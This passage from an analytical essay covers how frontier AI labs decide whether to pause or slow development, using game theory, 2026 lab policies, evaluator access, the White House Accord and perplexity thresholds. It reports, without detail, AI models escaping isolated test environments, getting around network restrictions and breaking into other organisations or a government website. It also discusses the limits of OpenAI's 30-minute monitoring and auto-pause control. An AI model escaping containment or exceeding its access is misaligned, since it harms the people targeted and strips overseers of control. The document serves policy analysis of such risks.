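| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
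| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No required delay |

The last row follows from the others, though it isn't in the appendix. It covers the situation that people worry about most. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves those decisions to its own judgement.

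The leader's clause resembles the earlier formula in which a leader's pause delays the frontier by at most its lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead, needs six months to finish its safety work, and regards a one-month lead as insignificant. It must wait about three months and may then proceed with half of that work done. This makes some sense if the danger depends only on how capable the world's best model is, because waiting beyond the lead doesn't slow the frontier. It makes less sense if the danger is that Anthropic's own model escapes during a test, because every extra month of safety work would reduce that risk, however close its rivals were.

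The clause about careful competitors becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If four competitors have highly capable models, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 41 percent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence of those safeguards. If it could get that evidence for each careful competitor only half the time, the clause would apply in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

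Anthropic may already be near the bar, so the appendix may soon have practical consequences. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the increase to AI itself. The estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic has reached the bar, because the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and to a faster baseline than last year's pace.

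### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 clause, described earlier, has the opposite default. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm, among other conditions, that a rival's release has really changed the risk. Anthropic's old exception worked much the same way. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

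The starting point matters most when a lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. Without evidence about rivals, OpenAI's clause leaves the strong safeguards in place, while Anthropic's leaves the delay optional. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If that is right, OpenAI could seldom justify using its exception.

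The rewritten framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could keep the clause, tighten it or copy Anthropic's approach. Google DeepMind's framework also allows comparison with competitors, which lowered its score in the independent assessment mentioned earlier. So all three companies' rules depend at least partly on what their rivals do.

### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic explains its change of policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this could make the world less safe, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

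The argument works only if rivals take over much of the paused lab's activity, they are more dangerous than it is, or the lab loses influence that was making them safer. In the earlier displacement example, restraint reduced risk by half a percentage point when 30 percent of the lab's business moved to a more dangerous rival.

Even a small influence can reverse that result. Suppose the rivals' other activities carry a 10 percent risk, which would rise to 10.5 percent without the lab's research and example. That increase would cancel the whole benefit of restraint. A lab therefore doesn't have to claim much influence to justify carrying on. But an effect of half a percentage point is far too small to measure, so neither the lab nor its critics can check the claim.

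A lab that pauses for six weeks keeps its researchers, its published methods and most of its customers, but after two years it may have none of them. Anthropic's argument is quite convincing for a long pause and weak for a short one, but its policy doesn't distinguish between them.

A pause might also increase a lab's influence. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments or other labs to act on the collective problem. In its argument, Anthropic counts only the influence that a pausing lab would lose. It also assumes that rivals would not change speed, although in Gan's model they slow down a little when one lab does.

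### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He accepts that the biggest change is giving up the implied promise to pause alone. One of his arguments for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into very costly safeguards or a pause. He also thinks that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely and that the highest security standards aren't currently achievable.

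Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept most of it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer dropping it openly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that a model added little risk when it added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

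They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge attracts public anger and perhaps a regulator's attention. Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it publishes a report that acknowledges an unacceptably high risk but justifies the release. They would have liked Anthropic to add promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. And if the real obstacle is the difficulty of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then.

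Their preference for honesty depends on how unlikely the old pledge was to work, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But if a lab would otherwise go ahead with every dangerous release, a pledge it keeps only one time in five still prevents one in five of them. It isn't obvious whether that benefit outweighs the temptation to understate risks.

Other critics say that this type of condition excuses everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes its author's past description of an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did, as one that "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to the clause about careful competitors. If every lab adopted that clause and then waited for strong evidence about the others, all of them could race without breaking a promise, leaving them in the stag hunt equilibrium that everyone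 likes less.

The charge doesn't apply to the whole policy. The clause for a lab with a clear lead and the protections against chemical and biological weapons don't depend on whether anyone else is careful. Williams and Freund worry more about imitation, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

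Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and announced Mythos in April. It could either release the model with its existing safeguards or keep it from the public until it had better ones. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that, if it had been released, anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser.

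Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos and first gave access to around forty companies so that they could repair important software. The Ship/Delay game left out this early access option. General release followed in June, once stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. But withholding a model from the public may not keep unauthorised users out. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of the announcement.

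Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei put the loss at "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic and gave no figure for lost revenue, so this is an interested party's rough estimate. It is plausible, though, since four months is a long time in this market.

The rival's technical development that Constantin mentions is GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Anthropic said in October nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said this about eight months after it first had such a model and six months after defenders got one. If a rival had released an equally capable model in May, the last month of Anthropic's restraint would have protected very little. As it was, defenders had a real head start. None of this shows whether the Chinese developer changed its plans because Anthropic waited.

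The episode is also a small test of the argument behind version 3.0. Anthropic held back alone for four months and lost part of its lead, but it remained one of the leading labs. One case can't show that a longer pause would do as little harm.

### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI then had to choose between launching its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and waiting until it had more experience with its new controls. It launched Astra in early September. Pausing training slows later models but doesn't by itself delay one that is nearly ready to sell.

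OpenAI's main new control, according to Fortune (2026), is a monitoring system that alerts safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, an automatic pause follows. Experts welcomed such measures, but some said more was needed. The system can't stop behaviour it doesn't detect, and a fast agent can do a lot in half an hour.

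Outside testers can't easily judge a control of this kind, because testing a released model doesn't reveal how often the monitor misses something during training inside OpenAI. Even when agents misbehave in public, outsiders may not be able to tell whose they are. After AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found tactics like those of agents it had previously traced to OpenAI, but couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

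Holding Astra back would have been expensive. Demand for it used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, reports Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. (Those rejected subscribers would be useful to anyone who wants to estimate displacement, since some of them presumably went to a rival.)

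Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with his staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with rival labs. This is consistent with what OpenAI had just done, because a lab in a stag hunt would also ship while it looked for partners. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to seem cooperative would do the same, so we can't infer much from the remark about which game OpenAI thought it was playing.

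### OpenAI stops training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

After a model got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI chose the 11-day stop mentioned earlier, though it could have repaired the one affected training run and continued with the rest. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the new model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

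These two decisions dealt with different dangers. A single lab can cause a disaster if its model escapes during training, so OpenAI reduced that risk by stopping, even if every rival carried on, and displacement hardly mattered. With GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could switch to another company's model, so the benefit of holding back depended partly on how safe that model was.

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, again without giving a figure. Its main rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly scornful of calls for restraint.

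These launches don't show that the rivals ignored OpenAI's pause or took advantage of it, because a company that launches a model in October has usually been preparing it for months. Detecting a response would require comparing how each rival used its chips and research staff before and after the pause. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which covers the right weeks, but its published estimate compares Anthropic's progress with the previous year's. That comparison is far too coarse to show the effect of 11 days.

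### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first stage of training, on its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic could have begun on schedule and improved its security along the way. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work isn't satisfactory by January.

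Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. By the earlier formula, the pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks only if Anthropic leads by at least that much. The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks of the year and worked at twice last year's pace for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at last year's pace. In practice, a delay in pretraining doesn't stop its other research.

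Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but the rise is a poor measure of its cost. Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, and to give people time to study each new model first.

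A simple calculation suggests how much such a wait would slow things down. Suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as they did with its predecessor. If they have to go on using the old model for w days, the next model arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s)

days, provided that there is enough work left to fill the wait. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, so the table includes those periods as well.

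| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each model is only slightly better at research than the last, a 14-day wait delays Anthropic by two or three days per generation. This is a small setback for Anthropic and barely slows the frontier. The delay grows as models become better at research, which is when slowing down would be most useful, but it can never exceed the wait. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period.

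After the November launches, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It shouldn't be counted as a response to Anthropic's restraint, because OpenAI must have prepared it before Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches also points out that it contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. In the essay, OpenAI says it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though competitors could learn from the figures. That would be a change in behaviour if the company carried it out. Google's last launch came 12 days before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a reaction to that essay either.

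### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic's decisions would matter more if other labs copied them, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they do. In what he calls a race to the top, a careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract employees, customers and favourable coverage, so competitors have to match it. He admits a tension in this strategy, which works best for a lab in the lead even though staying in the lead speeds up the field.

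Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with an obvious stake in the conclusion. The interest he describes also doesn't show that the other companies adopted the practice.

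The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence, because anyone can read them. Eleven companies followed Anthropic after 2023, and several governments have since drawn on these frameworks in their laws. But the companies may have been responding to public pressure that would have existed without Anthropic. If labs did adopt pause clauses because Anthropic had one, they may also drop them when Anthropic does, as Williams and Freund fear.

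Amodei told his critic in October that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals sometimes used this strictness as a selling point against the company. Commercial pressure seems to discourage caution, at least for that safeguard.

By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had built systems that detect a misbehaving model and stop it. This doesn't prove that one copied the other. Both had also discovered that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, and two companies with the same problem may well arrive at the same solution independently. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a lab adopted a burdensome practice soon after a rival did, without having had an incident of its own, and then kept it up when it became inconvenient.

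All of this assumes that outsiders can see what a lab is doing, and Tech Trenches argues that they can't. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company decides which work counts as capability research and which counts as exempt safety work.

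The delay has some independent support. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, and the critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus can't show how long Anthropic would have needed anyway, or how much safer the extra weeks will make the model.

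The critique also notes that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, although its author admits to having no proof that the timing was deliberate. The coincidence is weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic launched models in September and November and listed its shares ten days after the second launch, so almost any statement it made that autumn would have fallen close to a launch or the listing.

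Verification is possible, because METR has already worked inside Anthropic and interviewed its staff. An evaluator with that access could confirm when pretraining began and check computing logs to see which research jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. The evaluator would also need to be free to publish its findings. In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

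## Promises and agreements between labs

Labs can delay the frontier longer by pausing together than by pausing alone. If only one leading American lab pauses, another reaches its position within a few months, whereas a pause by all of them holds the frontier in place until a Chinese developer catches up, which could take most of a year by Amodei's estimates. But each lab has to expect the others to keep their word, and whether that is reasonable depends on which game-theoretic model fits their situation.

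### What signing changes

An unconditional commitment binds a lab whatever its rivals do, while a conditional commitment binds it only if specified others do the same. A commitment is enforceable if somebody else, such as a court, can punish the lab for breaking it. Most business contracts are both conditional and enforceable.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI decides whether a rival fits that description, so rivals can't rely much on the promise.

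Suppose two labs agree to delay. With the stag hunt payoffs from earlier, a lab whose rival keeps the agreement gets 47.5 by keeping it too and 44 by shipping, so it has no reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same lab gets 47.5 by keeping the agreement and 68 by shipping, a gain of 20.5. Each lab therefore has a reason to break the agreement even if it trusts the other to keep it.

An assurance contract binds its signatories only once enough others have signed, which removes most of the danger in a stag hunt. Without a contract, a lab should delay only if it is more than 72 percent sure that its rival will too, but it can sign a contract however unsure it is about its rival. If the rival doesn't sign, the lab is free to ship and gets 20, as it would have anyway. If both sign, both can delay and get 47.5.

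Signing is enough here only if both labs have stag hunt payoffs. A lab that thinks the risks are lower may have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which case it would sign and then ship anyway. Even a lab with stag hunt payoffs that has decided to ship gets 44 instead of 20 if its rival waits, so it also has a reason to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a lab will do.

A penalty can solve this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 20.5 makes it unprofitable to cheat on a rival that keeps the deal, provided the penalty is certain to be imposed. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty has to be more than 41. Both labs would be willing to sign an assurance contract with such a penalty, because each gets 47.5 if the contract takes effect and 40 if it doesn't.

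With more than two labs, someone has to decide how many must sign before a contract takes effect. Suppose five labs would each sign with 90 percent probability, independently of the others. A contract that needs all five takes effect 59 percent of the time, and one that needs four takes effect 92 percent of the time. The four-signature contract may leave one lab free to ship while the others wait. That is tolerable if the danger comes from separate accidents at each lab. If the danger depends on the world's best model and the lab that didn't sign is close to the frontier, the contract achieves little.

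### What verification is worth

Labs that meet repeatedly can punish each other without a court. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma once a year, and each delays until it sees the other ship, after which it ships every year. Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of one unit of next year's payoff. A lab that cheats gets 68 in the first year and 40 a year from then on. Delay lasts if

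47.5 ≥ (1 − δ) × 68 + δ × 40

which gives δ ≥ 20.5/28, or about 0.73. If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheater collects 68 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.73, so δ has to be at least 0.86. With three years it has to be at least 0.90.

A lab's discount factor reflects both its impatience and the chance that the race will end before the next payoff. Suppose a lab discounts next year's money by 10 percent and sees a 15 percent chance that somebody will win the race permanently within the year. Its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. It will keep the agreement if its rival would notice cheating within one year, but not if that would take two. If both labs know which round will be the last, the threat of punishment doesn't work. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both labs ship then. They therefore have nothing to lose by shipping in the round before,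 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

These thresholds assume that the labs carry on as usual after a disaster. If a disaster ended the game for good, the thresholds would fall to about 0.57 and 0.69, because cheating would also shorten the time both labs could expect to stay in business.

Verification is valuable to the labs in this example only if their discount factor is between 0.73 and 0.86. More patient labs would delay even with slow detection, and less patient ones would ship even with fast detection. For labs in that range, cutting the detection time from two years to one raises each lab's payoff from 40 to 47.5 a year, a combined gain of 15. It also lowers the yearly risk of disaster from 20 to 5 percent. If a disaster would cost the public 1,000, the public gains 150 a year, ten times as much as the labs. A government therefore has a good reason to pay for inspectors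 even if the labs won't. The inspectors would have to be accurate as well as quick, because a false alarm would also start the race.

### Four proposals from 2026

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure enforces the pause. In the next, they agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In a stricter version, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires tests and pauses. The labs' own proposals in 2026 were mostly at the weak end of this range.

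| Proposal | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own pledge | Whether a lab follows the practices it claims, subject to redactions | Public criticism |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, but not legally | Whether auditors and board committees exist | Bad publicity |
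| Capability thresholds, November | Nobody yet | A test score, if labs can agree on the test | Not specified |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It contains no promises that anyone could break. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. It could matter a lot in a stag hunt, where two labs that would both like to wait may release their models only because each doubts that the other will wait.

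The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so rivals learn something about the people who make these decisions. But signing required little of them, and a leader who planned to race would also want the government to build tools for slowing everyone else down.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each lab would give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. A lab can take only the first step without partners. Anthropic committed to that step whatever others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry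 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed the plan within nine hours. They may not all have backed the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would delay releases but do nothing about a model that escapes during a test.

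Embedded evaluators could help labs learn sooner when a rival cheats, which cooperation in the repeated game requires, though they don't slow any lab down themselves. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to go slower and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

By mid-October, six employees of METR had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

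In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that the labs aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) support this. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

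This may be good enough for an agreement on speed. A rival only needs to know whether a training run began before the agreed date, not how Anthropic trains a model, and METR could report that without giving away any secrets. But the rival would have to take METR's word for it, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. This helps, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may still soften its criticism. A single auditor for all the labs, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, would be harder for any one lab to replace, and its findings would be easier to compare.

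If an evaluator catches a lab cheating, the only penalty is public criticism. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, that criticism would outweigh the gain from cheating only if it made the lab lose a fifth of the whole market. If the loss would be smaller, the criticism can deter cheating only by alerting rivals who can respond in the next round.

### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. An independent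 committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

The companies accept these duties whether or not the law requires them, and under the accord no company's duties depend on what the others do. The accord is therefore a set of unconditional commitments rather than an assurance contract. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

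Anyone can find out whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee, but it is much harder to tell whether its controls are any good. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, so six companies could each pass a different test. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires them to publish anything, so a rival might learn nothing from an audit.

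The accord also includes no promise about speed that labs could break, so Gan's model predicts that it would reduce risk without slowing the race. Its most useful provision may be the regular meetings to set standards, since the companies could use those meetings to negotiate a limit.

### Shared capability thresholds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he suggested that labs could define such a standard by agreeing not to pass a set level of capability until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes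 out before it answers.

He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

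The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's scores. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to the typical probabilities in the middle column.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes productive use of written reasoning |
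| 0.76 | 47% | A model begins to solve long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | OpenAI expects new capabilities but doesn't know which |

A threshold of this kind is more precise than a promise to go slower, and a lab can measure a model's score before releasing it. An evaluator inside the lab could report a breach while the model was still in training, so rivals would hear of it early.

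But perplexity scores have to mean the same thing at every lab, and at present they don't. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own unpublished code, which other labs can't use to test their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that labs use different training and test data, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that perplexity doesn't translate directly into ability at particular tasks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objects that labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that labs divide text into tokens differently.

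An outside evaluator could solve some of these problems by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every lab's model on it. Averaging the score over characters instead of tokens would allow comparisons between models that divide text differently. A lab whose training data happened to resemble the test text would still get a lower (better) score than its model's general ability justified.

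The most serious weakness on Pachocki's list is that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab could stop just short of the limit, put all its effort into better reasoning, and build a much more dangerous model without breaking the agreement. This is presumably why Pachocki wants the limits to use other measurements too, but each additional test gives labs something else to dispute.

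Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of thresholds in OpenAI's essay of 30 November, but the essay doesn't specify a first limit or who would enforce it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay also doesn't say what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when Pachocki published it. OpenAI did put itself at a small competitive disadvantage by publishing its own scores first, whereas the signatories of the employees' statement gave up nothing.

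A fixed limit also affects labs unequally, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A leader with a large advantage therefore has the most reason to refuse the limit, or to argue for one that it won't reach for another year.

### Is pacing a cartel?

Competitors that agree to produce less form a cartel, and a joint delay can look much like one. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint delay raises the labs' combined payoff from 80 to 95. If customers would have gained 30 from getting a model early, they lose that gain. Joint delay also lowers the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, so it benefits the public as a whole only if a disaster would harm the public by more than 200. The labs profit from the agreement either way, so their enthusiasm for it is not evidence that it benefits anyone else.

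Pacing agreements between labs could violate American antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade and that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements, including price fixing and agreements whose sole purpose is to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means the court doesn't examine their effects. If a court put a pacing agreement in this category, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

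A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer, but it leaves out the agreement to slow down, which is the part that would change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a lab that kept an unlawful pacing agreement couldn't sue one that broke it.

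*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the antitrust problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because a lab can admit them without making an agreement with its competitors. Amodei accepts that limits on speed may require the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. OpenAI says that it will develop standards with other labs "with or without government support", and it wants shared standards to cover when development should slow or stop. Without that support, the legal risk seems considerable. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit, and providing it would take the government very little effort.

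A lab could sincerely want a joint limit and still refuse to slow down first, because a lab that delays alone gets 17 instead of 40 in the prisoner's dilemma and 11 instead of 20 in the stag hunt. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He is right that antitrust law lets a lab slow down alone, but a refusal wouldn't prove his charge. Both companies later held back models on their own.

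Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei's essay makes this objection easier by promising developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what the members of a cartel want. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made an international version of the charge, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

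A limit can be worth having even if the company that proposes it would profit from it. The profit motive is a much stronger objection to letting the labs choose the number. They would have a strong incentive to pick one that hurt newcomers more than themselves, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had chosen it in good faith.

### Deterrence between states

States that can't agree might still hold each other back with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those failed. They expect fear of this to deter states from trying, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the earlier RAND example,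 a country that accelerated alone could expect 66 instead of 60. If sabotage would lower that figure by 20, a 30 percent chance of sabotage would cancel the gain. The main objection is that the threat needs a clear line and a reliable way to tell when a rival crosses it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI capabilities grow gradually and partly in secret. A state might therefore act too late because it waited for certainty, or start a war because it mistook an ordinary training run for a threat.

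## How regulators choose between imperfect rules

Unlike voluntary promises, laws are enforceable in court and don't expose the labs that follow them to antitrust risk. But a regulator still has much the same problem as a lab considering slowing down alone. It can bind only some developers, it knows less about their models than they do, and other governments may react to its rules.

Most proposals cover only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Thresholds spare small companies the cost of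 complying, but they also exempt a lab just below the cutoff. An American law also has little power over a lab that trains and sells its models in China.

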